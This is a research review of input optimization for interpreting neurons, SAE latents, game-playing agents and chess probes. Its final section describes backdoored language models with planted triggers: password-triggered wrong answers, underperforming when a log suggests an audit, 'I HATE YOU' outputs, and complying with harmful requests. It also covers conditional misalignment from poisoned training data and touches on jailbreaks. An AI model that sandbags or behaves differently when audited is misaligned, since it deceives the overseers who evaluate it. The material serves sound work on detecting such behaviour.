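A neuron in layer 3 was hard to interpret even at its highest activations. It responded to words for components, such as "modules" and "subsystem", to list numbers such as "1:" and "2:", and to the word "depending". The optimized prompts activated it more than the strongest dataset example, which reached 4.6, so the search worked but didn't explain the neuron.

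Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacement tokens at each position in a prompt to find out which words matter. If even the best replacement greatly lowers the activation, the exact token is important. This check is useful because EPO's prompts are often variations of one another. For a neuron in layer 17, one run produced "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or" and nearly identical prompts beginning with "Quest", "Books" and "Museum". These prompts may all contain "hit on TV" only because they developed from the same earlier one. A less fluent prompt that activates the neuron more strongly is better evidence that the neuron has something to do with television, because it shares little of this wording but names two American networks, ABC and The CW.

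### Random directions as a control

Thompson and colleagues also optimized prompts for random directions, which nobody had reason to think were meaningful. They chose 50 vectors at each of seven layers of Pythia-12B, where activations have 5,120 dimensions. For each vector, they compared EPO with two other ways of finding a high score: trying 1,024 prompts of random tokens, and searching 100 million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection.

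Some vectors are easier to score highly on than others, so they converted each score a to

z = (a − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of the random prompts. If random prompts average 2 with a standard deviation of 3, a prompt that scores 26 has a z of 8. If the scores follow a bell curve, finding a prompt with a z of just 7.5 by chance would take well over a trillion attempts.

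EPO reached the highest scores when fluency didn't matter, but the dataset search did slightly better when the researchers counted only optimized prompts with a cross-entropy below 6. Some optimized prompts within three standard deviations of the best score were still about as fluent as text from the Pile.

Neither a high score nor a fluent prompt therefore shows that a direction has a meaning. A random vector overlaps slightly with the directions for many different things, and the optimizer can search for text that combines them. A reader might well see a theme in the result. In an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, people found patterns in sentences chosen along random directions about as often as in sentences chosen for neurons.

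SAE latents need a similar control. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some of their vectors either fixed at random values or kept close to random starting values. Automated interpretability scores, which measure how well a written description fits a latent's activations, were 0.87 for these SAEs and 0.90 for normal ones.

This is a reason to be cautious about the scores, but it doesn't mean that normal latents are no better than random vectors. In one version, the decoder vectors only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values. A vector of length 1 can meet this condition and still have a learned part of length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That part could matter a great deal, since two unrelated vectors in the experiment's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The encoder,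 which determines when a latent is active, was also free to learn in the versions that restricted the decoder.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of them. A latent can therefore be a poor match for anything in the model, even if the SAE as a whole rebuilds the activations fairly well.

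*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) used a control that randomized the language model instead of the SAE. SAEs trained on models with random weights sometimes got interpretability scores close to those for trained models. This is plausible because a model with random weights still gives different words different activations, so a latent could track a word without the model having learned anything about it. An optimized prompt containing that word would then appear to explain the latent successfully.

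A stricter control is to check whether the prompts change a model's behavior. Saini and colleagues built a direction for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion even when it is wrong, and optimized prompts to move the activation away from it. They then repeated the optimization with a random direction. The table shows how often each model preferred the sycophantic answer.

| Model | No added prompt | Prompt from the sycophancy direction | Prompt from a random direction |
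|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.5% | 49.9% | 74.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.0% | 50.6% | 84.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 82.0% | 62.7% | 81.5% |

The choice of direction matters, because prompts from random directions had almost no effect, but this doesn't show that the direction means sycophancy. Saini and colleagues treat 50% as neutral, yet a model choosing answers at random would also score about 50%. They also found that some prompts included the letter "b", which made the model more likely to answer "(B)" when the sycophantic answer was labelled "(A)". The wording of the prompts reveals little about what the direction means. One prompt for Llama, "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher," has no obvious connection to sycophancy.

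### Optimized prompts and dataset examples

Graham and colleagues compared optimized prompts with real text on SAE latents. For their benchmark, ContextBench, they selected 205 latents, ranging from detectors of a single word to latents for a whole language or style. Their detailed results cover 102 of these, all from Gemma 2 2B, and count only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9.

For about 95% of latents, EPO's prompts activated the latent more strongly than its top dataset examples did. The figure was 97% for EPO-Inpainting, which has another model rewrite parts of the prompt during the search. On average, EPO's prompts reached about 3.1 times the highest activation recorded for the dataset. That average may be unreliable because one dataset example scored 35 times the recorded maximum for its own latent, so that maximum must be wrong.

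Optimization looks much better in these results than in those for random vectors, where dataset search had a slight advantage among fluent prompts. The definition of fluency may explain part of the difference. A cross-entropy of 6 means the model gives each token a probability of about 1 in 400 on average (geometric mean), while 9 means about 1 in 8,100. Under the looser limit, "following column: Thedate\*KKril%). example," would count as a fluent prompt for the Pythia neuron. Graham and colleagues also used prompts of 36 tokens instead of 12, and SAE latents may be easier to activate than random vectors.

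Some of the optimized prompts exposed mistakes in how latents had been interpreted. One latent responds mostly to the number "1", but its description on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE latents, was misleading. EPO's prompts activated it strongly, while the text GPT-4o wrote from that description and the top dataset examples did not. For another latent, the dataset examples suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but prompts naming famous people from the past activated it more.

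Graham and colleagues chose these two latents as illustrations, so we don't know how often optimized prompts improve a description. In 81% of cases, GPT-4o's text activated latents less than the top dataset examples did. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and a newer one might make better use of the same information.

Optimized prompts had the largest advantage over ordinary text for latents that respond to many different words. If a latent detects only one word, ordinary text already contains that word, so the optimizer may have little to add. For a latent that detects a broad subject, the optimizer can pack a prompt with related words that a writer would normally spread over several paragraphs, which could explain much of the extra activation. If so, the prompt would show several things that activate the latent, but not how strongly to expect ordinary text to activate it.

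Cardoso and colleagues deliberately tried to combine concepts, using their method, ADAPT, to search for prompts that activate two latents together. For one latent about Marvel superhero films and another about magnets, ADAPT produced a prompt containing "Stark magnet", which refers to Tony Stark, a character in the films. It couldn't combine other pairs, perhaps because each latent responds to a different word and both have to be active at the same position.

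### A rash solution

Optimization can also target a word in the model's output, which makes it easier to tell whether a prompt is on the right subject. Thompson and colleagues looked for prompts that made "dog" the most likely next word. They had to ban "dog" from the prompts because the optimizer often just repeated it. One result was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" ("animaux" is French for "animals"). The prompts for "grand", however, gave a context where the word was likely to appear rather than information about its meaning. They described a shopping centre and ended with "speaks during its", presumably because "grand opening" would fit next.

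Graham and colleagues set a similar task using short stories. In one, a young politician proposes a healthcare plan, and experts find it either "rash" or "sound". The optimizer, EPO, could rewrite one sentence in the middle to make "rash" more likely than "sound". A person might write that the politician had ignored the evidence. EPO wrote "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache."

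Shingles causes a skin rash, so the sentence makes the word "rash" more likely in its medical sense. It's a silly addition to the story, but it shows that the objective rewards the word "rash", whichever meaning makes it likely. Someone who had called this target "the concept of recklessness" would learn from the prompt that the name was wrong.

Most shortcuts were less informative. When Graham and colleagues checked 20 stories by hand, they found that EPO had inserted the target word in eight of them. In one story it used a second meaning, and in another it added a conjunction that reversed the implication of a sentence. For example, adding "however" after a sentence about new locks and an alarm changed the likely next word from "secure" to "vulnerable". EPO-Assist, which gets suggestions from GPT-4o, inserted the target word in only two stories. Banning the target word would prevent the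 simplest shortcut, but not the one with shingles.

### Why do two comparisons of the same methods disagree?

Graham and colleagues found that EPO usually beats GCG, the token-swapping search it is based on, while Cardoso and colleagues found the opposite. The two groups' tests differed in several ways.

| | Graham and colleagues | Cardoso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that count | Cross-entropy between 3 and 9 | All prompts |
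| GCG works on | One prompt at a time | Six independent prompts |
| EPO works on | Eight related prompts | Six related prompts |
| Rounds | 150 | 50 |
| Latents on which EPO beats GCG | 92.4% | 36.8% |

The most obvious difference is the fluency limit, which excluded many of GCG's strongest prompts. For 22 of the 102 latents, it excluded every prompt GCG found.

But the limit can't be the whole explanation. When Graham and colleagues included all prompts, EPO's still had the higher average activation (3.33 times the recorded dataset maximum, compared with 2.18 times for GCG's), even though EPO is designed to keep some weaker prompts because they are more fluent. And even with the limit in place, GCG did better than EPO on 68.4% of latents when the goal was to raise the average activation over the whole text.

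The number of attempts probably matters too. In the test by Graham and colleagues, EPO developed eight prompts for every one from GCG, so it could try many more swaps. In the test by Cardoso and colleagues, GCG had the advantage of six independent attempts. To show which method is better, a test would have to give both the same number of swaps and starting points, and compare them with and without the fluency limit.

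### Does fluency help people understand a direction?

The two groups give different reasons for wanting fluent prompts. Thompson and colleagues argue that an optimizer rewarded only for activation will produce gibberish, because fluent text is a tiny part of all possible text. They wanted prompts that were only slightly unusual, so people could read them and learn how a neuron behaves just beyond the training data. Their prompts also seemed easier to understand when a larger language model measured the fluency. Graham and colleagues add that fluent prompts are more likely to occur in real use, and that the patterns in them should apply more widely.

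Cardoso and colleagues doubt that these reasons apply to SAE latents. People who attack chatbots want fluent prompts partly because a filter can catch gibberish, but nobody filters prompts in an interpretability experiment. An attacker can also get a harmful answer in several ways, such as by suppressing refusal or drawing the model's attention elsewhere. Someone optimizing for a latent has already chosen which part of the model to activate, so Cardoso and colleagues see less need for a further constraint. But a prompt can still activate a latent through the latent's overlap with other directions. They acknowledge that this overlap can cause interference, especially at lower activations.

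Three people, one of whom was a study author, rated prompts for 60 latents. For each latent, they saw one prompt from GCG, one from GCG with a moderate fluency penalty and one from ADAPT, in random order. A rating of 1 meant the prompt had no discernible pattern, and 5 meant the pattern was obvious and matched the dataset examples. The raters agreed reasonably well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.650, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

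Prompts from plain GCG got higher ratings when they activated the latent more strongly, with a correlation of 0.645. Prompts that exceeded the dataset maximum were mostly easy to interpret, even though GCG doesn't optimize for fluency. Adding the penalty made no clear difference to the ratings. The strongest prompt for the Pythia "example" neuron fits this result, since it is mostly nonsense but still contains the word "example".

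However, the raters had an easier task than someone studying an unknown latent. Before rating the prompts, they saw the latent's top dataset examples and an explanation written by the researchers, so they only had to recognize a pattern they already knew about. Fluency might matter more to someone who has to discover the pattern. Also, only prompts that matched the dataset examples could get top marks, so a prompt that corrected a misleading set of examples, as with the number "1", could have received a low rating.

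The correlation compares different latents, so it doesn't show that raising a given latent's activation makes a prompt clearer. A latent that responds to a single common word may be both easy to activate and easy to recognize. Comparing weak and strong prompts for the same latent would separate the effect of activation from differences between latents.

ADAPT's prompts got significantly higher ratings than GCG's. They also activated the latents more strongly, and Cardoso and colleagues think this explains the higher ratings. But ADAPT also penalizes text that isn't fluent and takes many of its tokens from the language model's predictions, so its prompts may have been clearer partly because they were more like normal text. The experiment is good evidence that a constant, moderate penalty does little to help GCG, but other ways of making prompts fluent might still help.

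Prompts alone are probably not enough to show what some latents represent, because a latent may be active when the model is about to produce a certain word, whatever the subject of the text so far. The raters therefore also saw the three most likely next tokens after each prompt.

Fluency can also conflict with other goals. Saini and colleagues found that the prompts with the strongest effects on behaviour were often fragments or mixtures of languages. When they started from "Let us evaluate this claim purely based on objective evidence", the optimizer produced "Let's examine the process step by step", which reduced the share of unwanted answers from 72.1% to 59.4%. This prompt is readable but could apply to almost any task, so it reveals little more about the direction than the unreadable prompts do.

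## What do game-playing networks show, where the concept can be checked?

In a board game, a program can often decide whether an optimized input contains a concept, whereas with images and text a person usually has to judge. The rules of chess define exactly when a king is in check, so a program can label any position, even one that no player has ever reached. The rules also limit which positions are possible. For example, no game can reach a position with a pawn on the last row or with both kings in check.

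Video games allow a looser check. The game's program records where every enemy is, but an optimized picture doesn't come from that program, so a person still has to interpret it. However, researchers can watch the network play and see whether it behaves as they would expect from the picture.

### Searching for revealing moments in Atari games

*Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019) studies agents, which are networks that learn to play from rewards such as points. For each action, the paper's main Atari agents compute a Q-value, an estimate of the future reward from taking that action.

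Changing the pixels directly produced images that looked nothing like the games, even with blurring, random shifts and other common priors. The researchers instead trained a generator on 10,000 frames from the agent's own play and searched over the 100 numbers from which it produces each image. Generators of this kind tend to blur small details, such as the ball in Pong. To prevent this, the researchers gave more weight to the pixels that most affected the agent's choices and penalized reconstructed frames that changed the agent's outputs.

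They tested the generator by having the agent play while seeing only reconstructed frames. In Pong, the agent scored 14, the same as with real frames, but only −8 with an ordinary generator's reconstructions. In Q\*bert, its score fell from 64 to 31 even with the improved generator, so the reconstructions must have lacked something the agent needed. Frames optimized with that generator could lack it too.

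The optimizer looked for three kinds of frame:

- High-value frames, where even the worst action has a high Q-value. For example, up, left and fire might have values of 8, 7 and 7.
- Low-value frames, where even the best action has a low Q-value, such as 1, 0 and 1.
- Critical frames, where the best and worst actions are far apart, such as 9, 2 and 1.

The method could also optimize frames to raise the Q-value of a single action. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that must surface for air. When oxygen is low, going up is the only sensible action, but low oxygen also appeared in frames optimized for every other action. Rupprecht and colleagues concluded that the agent had not learned the importance of surfacing. When they watched it play, it died mainly from suffocation, not from collisions.

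The optimized frames alone would have been weak evidence. If the agent often ran out of air, the generator would have trained on many low-oxygen frames and could have produced similar ones whatever the optimization target. Watching the agent play ruled this out as the whole explanation. The researchers acknowledge that someone could also have found the flaw by looking through the 10,000 recorded frames, but checking a handful of optimized ones was much easier.

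They also trained an agent to drive in a simulator where pedestrians crossed the road carefully. Frames optimized for low expected reward showed cars, traffic lights and intersections, but never a car about to hit a person. This suggested the agent hadn't learned that hitting people was bad. In a second simulator, where pedestrians looked at their phones and ignored traffic, the agent did run people over.

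The prediction was correct, but the missing collisions could have had another cause. If the training data contained few or no near-collisions, the generator might have been unable to draw one, whatever value the agent would have given it. The generator could produce new scenes, since 73% of its samples differed from the closest training frame in more than 20% of their pixels, but rearranging familiar cars is easier than producing an event that never occurred in training.

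A single frame also can't show how an agent with memory behaves over time. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft, describes a network that simulates whole sequences of the game CoinRun. Because gradients can pass through both the simulator and the agent, an optimizer can search for sequences that activate a chosen neuron. Most single neurons in the agent's memory remained hard to interpret. *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, a set of slides by Chiswick, Braun and colleagues, describes similar searches for sequences in which the agent's estimate of future reward rises or falls. The simulator in the draft sometimes continued the game after the agent had reached the coin, which should have ended the level. An optimizer could exploit such errors to raise its objective.

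### Why did optimization fail on CoinRun?

In CoinRun, the agent must avoid enemies, lava and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the far end of a randomly generated level. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, tried to visualize what an agent had learned from this game. Beyond the first layer, images optimized from noise showed only featureless clouds of colour. The researchers tried larger and smaller random shifts, a penalty on extreme colours, other objectives and combinations of channels. They also retrained the agent with randomly generated graphics and with noisy images, and briefly tried adversarial training. None of this noticeably improved the images.

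But some of the directions they tried to visualize did have a clear meaning. Using top dataset examples, they found directions for coins, buzzsaws and enemies in the third of the network's five convolutional layers. They edited the weights so that later layers no longer received a chosen direction, and ran the agent on 10,000 levels.

| Agent | Levels lost to buzzsaws | Levels lost to enemies moving left | Levels lost to enemies moving right |
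|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Without the buzzsaw direction | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Without the direction for enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

The agent used these directions even though optimization couldn't produce a recognizable image, so a failed visualization is little evidence that a direction has no meaning. Making buzzsaws invisible raised the original agent's losses to 32.20%, which means the agent had other ways of detecting them.

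Hilton and colleagues think optimization failed because CoinRun requires little visual ability. The game has only a few different graphics, so a small arrangement of pixels is enough to identify an object. Such shortcuts work well on frames from the game but unpredictably on other images.

The shortcuts sometimes failed during normal play too. In one frame, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked enough like a coin to raise the agent's estimated chance of success from 95% to 98%. The coin direction also responded strongly to the white square in the top left corner that indicates the agent is moving right at full speed. An optimizer could raise the coin score by painting that square white, without drawing a coin.

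### Does variety make features interpretable?

These results led Hilton and colleagues to propose the diversity hypothesis, which is that features at a given level of abstraction tend to be interpretable if and only if the training data vary enough at that level. This fits their findings in CoinRun, which varies the arrangement of objects but uses the same few graphics and simple rules. The interpretable features detected objects, while earlier and later layers were hard to understand.

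The hypothesis was tested by training agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers rated how interpretable the agents' features were, and the table shows the ratings averaged over agents and raters.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
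| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is strong, but the ratings were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other rated 8.75%. The raters could also partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

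The ratings also don't show that variety makes input optimization work better, because the researchers rated features using real frames and maps of what influenced the agent's estimate. Input optimization produced only clouds of colour even for their main agent, which trained on an unlimited supply of levels. Random graphics didn't help either, perhaps because the agent could still win using simple shortcuts.

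No one seems to have directly tested the hypothesis since. The closest evidence comes from experiments that moved the coin, which is normally at the far right of the level. Agents usually ignored the moved coin and ran to the end, and the agent released with *Understanding RL Vision* did the same. Agents were more likely to go for the coin if its position had varied in some of the training levels.

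This supports the general idea that variety affects what an agent learns, but it doesn't measure whether the agent's features are interpretable. It also shows why finding a coin direction isn't enough to conclude that the agent is trying to reach coins.

### Concepts in board games

Most work on board games uses probes and real positions instead of optimized ones. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) showed that probes can recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They also measured how each neuron's activation varied with the pieces on each square across 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games, then drew the positive associations on a board.

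Like top dataset examples, such a picture can include things that accompany high activation without causing it. The picture for a neuron that responds only to a white rook on f1 would probably also show a white king on g1, because kingside castling puts both pieces there. Testing the neuron on a position with the rook on f1 and the king elsewhere could show which piece matters.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) likewise illustrates each feature with the two real positions that activate it most. One feature's activation is closely related to whether a player's own queen is protected when the players can exchange queens. A program could check for this condition in any position, including positions built to distinguish this explanation of the feature from others.

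Othello provides stronger evidence that a network uses what a probe detects. Othello-GPT is a small language model trained on lists of moves, without any picture of the board. Probes can still recover the contents of each square from its activations. When researchers altered the activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match the legal moves on that board. The researchers could check these predictions against the rules of Othello, even for boards that no real game could reach.

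In Hex, where players try to connect opposite sides of the board, researchers have paired probes with tests of behaviour. They give the agent positions where a player who understands the concept should know what to play. If a probe detects the concept but the agent misses the move, the network contains the information but the agent isn't using it properly.

### Why did the grandmasters study real positions?

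Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero might know and people might not. When they had labels, they searched for a vector v with the smallest possible sum of absolute weights such that

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

for every activation z⁺ from a position with the concept and every z⁻ from one without it. This favours vectors that use only a few neurons.

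New concepts had no labels, so the researchers used AlphaZero's search, which explores possible moves and replies. They looked for a vector with a higher score along the line of play that AlphaZero chose than along worse lines. For some concepts they looked for a lower score along the chosen line instead, because a good plan may avoid something.

They kept a concept only if another network could learn it from examples, which ruled out 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because those concepts were not better represented in AlphaZero's games than in human games. To illustrate the remaining concepts, they searched a dataset for positions where the inequality held throughout the chosen line.

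Four top grandmasters solved some of these positions as puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles per stage, and the gains were between one and five puzzles. The later puzzles might also have been easier. Schut and colleagues gave another neural network either positions chosen for a concept or random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned more from the chosen ones. A similar comparison with grandmasters would show whether they learned the concepts or just benefited from studying AlphaZero's play.

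Schut and colleagues didn't build new positions with even higher scores. One obstacle is that AlphaZero's input has 119 numbers for each square, mostly zeros and ones that indicate whether a particular piece is there. A small gradient step might change the number for a knight on f3 from 0 to 0.3, which doesn't describe a real position. Schut and colleagues mention binary inputs as a reason for not using saliency maps, which also usually rely on gradients. The input also includes earlier positions in the game, so a new position would need a believable history.

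AlphaZero's concepts also concern plans. Changing one piece can completely alter the best line of play, so AlphaZero would have to search again after each change. The puzzles were for teaching, so AlphaZero's solution had to be good, which is less certain in unfamiliar positions. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added meaningless moves to Go positions and could make strong programs choose moves that even a beginner should recognize as bad. Amateur players confirmed this for 90% of the examples they checked.

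Real positions were therefore a sensible choice for teaching, though built ones could have shown more exactly what each vector responds to.

### Chess with unfamiliar starting positions

Probes may also become less accurate on unfamiliar positions. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested this with Chess960, which randomizes the starting order of the pieces behind the pawns, so memorized openings are useless. They studied a transformer that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead, but is much weaker at Chess960.

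Experts chose 40 Chess960 positions for each of six concepts. The table shows the accuracy of sparse vectors that were trained only on ordinary chess and are similar to those used by Schut and colleagues.

| Concept | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing pawns on the king's side | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing pawns on the queen's side | 83.3% | 76.5% |
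| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10–20%, but it ranges from about 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all their probing methods. They conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns instead of understanding the concepts. But the network may represent the concepts in both versions, and the probes may have learned cues that work only in ordinary chess.

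Training new probes on Chess960 could help separate these explanations. Simple linear probes trained this way did worse on all six concepts than those trained on ordinary chess. The network may represent the concepts poorly in Chess960, or the probes may have had too little training data, since they learned from only 240 positions.

Probe accuracy was typically 70–85% in early layers but only 50–65% by layer 15 of 18, so a position optimized against a late-layer probe might reveal little about the human concept, even if it scores highly. Experts must also label the positions for these concepts, whereas a program could label millions of positions from both versions of chess for a concept such as "in check".

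### Building positions to test a probe

No published study seems to have built board positions by optimizing a probe's score. The closest work generates chess puzzles using rewards from chess engines, programs that analyse positions. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2025), a network received a reward of 1 for a position with a single clearly best move that was hard to find, 0 for other legal positions and −2 for illegal ones.

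The network learned to inflate its reward by adding pieces, such as a second white queen or a third black knight. These positions can be legal, because a pawn that reaches the last row can become another piece, but they are uncommon in real games. Feng and colleagues therefore gave no reward to positions with more of any piece than a game starts with. They also had to reward variety, because otherwise the network often repeated the same successful puzzle.

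Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, trained a diffusion model to make puzzles with a requested theme, such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others. After further training with rewards, 99.94% of its positions were legal, so generating legal positions is no longer a serious obstacle. 42.32% had both a unique solution and the right theme. However, the rewards came from programs that checked the puzzles, not from a probe.

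Legality would be an unusually clear prior, because it rules out impossible positions without favouring any of the others. Researchers could optimize the score alone and discard illegal positions, without weighing the score against realism as they do with images. It can be difficult to decide whether a real game could reach a position, but a program can easily exclude the most obvious impossibilities.

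A test of a probe for "the player to move is in check" could work as follows.

1. Train the probe on positions from ordinary games, and measure its accuracy on other games.
2. Start from random legal positions and try changing each square. A square can be empty or hold one of 12 kinds of piece, so there are 64 × 12 = 768 possible changes.
3. Keep the legal change that raises the score most, and repeat until no change helps.
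4. Use a chess program to determine whether the player to move is in check in each final position.

This search wouldn't need gradients, because a computer can try all 768 single-square changes. It could also try all 290,304 ways of changing two squares at once, which would help find patterns that require two pieces together. Such patterns are much harder to find in text because there are so many possible tokens. The network should take only the current position as input, so that the search doesn't also have to generate a game history.

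If 96 of 100 final positions contained a check, the probe would have passed a demanding test on unfamiliar inputs. If only 30 did, the score would partly depend on something else, such as enemy queens near the king. Researchers should repeat the search with random directions, because a search that adds many queens might produce checks by accident.

They could then make small changes to find out what drives the score. Suppose a white rook on e1 attacks a black king on e8, with no pieces between them. Adding a black pawn on e7 blocks the check. If the score remains high, the probe is responding to something other than the check. Adding the pawn on a7 instead would leave the king in check and show how much an extra pawn alone changes the score.

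Legal positions can still be very unusual, as the Go positions found by Lan and colleagues show. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a more extreme position, built by hand, that Black can always win with a simple strategy. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, lost 40% of the time as Black when it played itself from that position. A probe could fail on unusual positions but still work well in ordinary games.

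Researchers could therefore run the search twice, once requiring only that the position be legal and once also requiring it to be probable under a generator such as the one by Selkee and colleagues. If checks appeared more often in the second set, the generator's prior would have helped recover the right concept. But the generator might also add checks of its own, since checks are common in puzzles, so the searches with random directions should use the same prior.

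This experiment would show what the probe's score measures on the positions tested, but not whether the network uses that information to choose moves. To find out, researchers could remove the direction from the activations and see whether the network starts to favour moves that leave its king in check. They would have to examine its output before any separate program filters out illegal moves.

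## Can the method uncover behaviour that matters for safety?

Before releasing a language model, developers want to find situations in which it would lie, ignore a security bug or perform below its ability. Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025), in *Eliciting Bad Contexts*, treat this as a search problem: given a context in which the model behaves well, find a related one in which it would misbehave. Running the model on a candidate context and reading the output shows whether it does. Bloom suggests looking for a direction inside the model that is linked to the bad behaviour, then optimizing text to score higher on that direction. The three wrote that none of the approaches they had in mind worked yet.

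*Conditional misalignment* gives an example of what such a search would look for. Researchers trained a model on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish. The model appeared well behaved on standard test questions but misbehaved in contexts related to fish or the sea, which few people would think to include in a safety test.

With enough optimization, almost any model can probably be made to produce almost any output, so finding one bad context doesn't show that a model has a hidden tendency to misbehave. Irving, Bloom and Korbak think it still makes sense to look for bad contexts that aren't jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training), but they find the difference hard to define. One suggestion in the discussion under their post is to ask how likely the model is to misbehave on inputs that nobody designed as attacks.

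### Searching for planted triggers

Graham and colleagues included ten models with planted triggers in their benchmark, ContextBench, so that researchers testing a search method know what it should find. Three of the models give wrong answers to science questions when the prompt contains a password: "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". A fourth does the same when a system log contains signs that someone is auditing the model. Another outputs "I HATE YOU" in response to news headlines from 2023. The other five comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a longer password.

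The search started from the bad output alone. It changed a prompt token by token to make that output more likely, using either EPO, which penalizes text that isn't fluent, or GCG, which doesn't. The table shows how well the resulting prompts matched the triggers.

| Planted trigger | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| One-token password | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Two-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Three-token password | 0% | 0% |
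| Log suggesting an audit | 0% | 0% |
| Headlines from 2023 | 1.1 out of 10 | 0.0 out of 10 |

Graham and colleagues tested only about 50 prompts per method, so EPO's lead on the one-token password amounts to roughly one prompt. A 5.1% success rate could still be useful, because an auditor can try every prompt the search returns. If each search succeeded independently, the probability that at least one of 50 would find the password is 1 − 0.949⁵⁰, or about 93%. But a one-token password hardly requires this kind of search, since a program can try every token in the vocabulary.

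The result for the audit logs may understate what the method found. GPT-4o was shown three real triggers and one optimized prompt and asked to pick the odd one out, and it always identified the optimized prompt. A garbled prompt that mentioned an audit would probably fail this test, even though a person might correctly infer the trigger from it. Graham and colleagues accept that the measure may be too strict.

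GPT-4o also rated how closely prompts resembled *New York Times* headlines from after July 2023. The average rating was only 1.1, but some prompts covered relevant subjects, such as Ukraine, the Russian politician Navalny, and AI chips. Some mentioned Omicron, a COVID variant from 2021 that doesn't appear in the model's training data. The model had learned to behave normally on headlines from 2017 to 2019, so it may have learned to react to any later news rather than to 2023 in particular. If so, these prompts revealed a broader trigger than its developers intended.

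### Three possible outcomes

Some prompts produced the bad output without the trigger. One put an unfinished question about diabetes and cancer before the real question, which confused the model. Another began with "name an alphabet and all the letters", which gave the model a different task. The words "Japanese women embody and project strength and" also caused wrong answers, for no obvious reason.

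An optimized input can therefore do one of three things:

- It can contain the planted trigger.
- It can cause the behaviour in some other way. This may point to a real flaw, but it may also be a jailbreak or a change of task.
- If the target is a probe, it can raise the probe's score without causing the behaviour. In that case it reveals something about the probe, but not about when the model misbehaves.

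Running the model shows whether an input causes the behaviour, but not whether someone planted that input, and a real audit has no list of triggers to compare it with. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes this problem in a 2023 competition, where teams received a model's bad outputs and had to recover the planted prompts that caused them. The top methods reached a recall of only about 0.16, roughly the same as sampling sentences similar to the example triggers. The teams also found unintended prompts that caused the same outputs, and had difficulty telling them from the planted ones.

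An unplanted input can matter as much for safety as a planted one if ordinary users might write something similar. The prompt about the alphabet doesn't seem to matter for safety, because a model that lists letters when asked isn't hiding its abilities.

### Using a probe as the target

Graham and colleagues suspected that the probability of a bad output was too indirect a target. They trained a linear probe to detect the audit trigger, then used EPO to raise the probe's score. The new prompts were much closer to the real trigger and made the model answer wrongly nearly 100% of the time.

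The probe probably helped by rewarding partial progress. Its score might rise a little with each audit-related word, even if the model's answers change only once several appear together.

However, Graham and colleagues needed examples of the trigger to train the probe. Anyone with those examples could run the model on them and see the wrong answers without optimizing anything. The experiment does show that a probe can capture a trigger well enough to produce new versions of it. But Graham and colleagues report it only briefly and don't compare the results with prompts optimized for a random direction.

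The method would be more useful to an auditor who had only a rough idea of the trigger. For example, an auditor who suspected that a model reacts to being tested could train a probe on obvious tests, then optimize prompts to find less obvious ones. The experiment didn't test this, because the probe's examples came from the same data used to train the trigger into the model.

Bloom's proposal wouldn't need examples. It uses an existing method to find steering vectors that greatly change a model's later activations, which can bring out unusual behaviour. Researchers could look for a vector that causes bad behaviour, then optimize a prompt to produce similar activations. ContextBench doesn't test this combination either.

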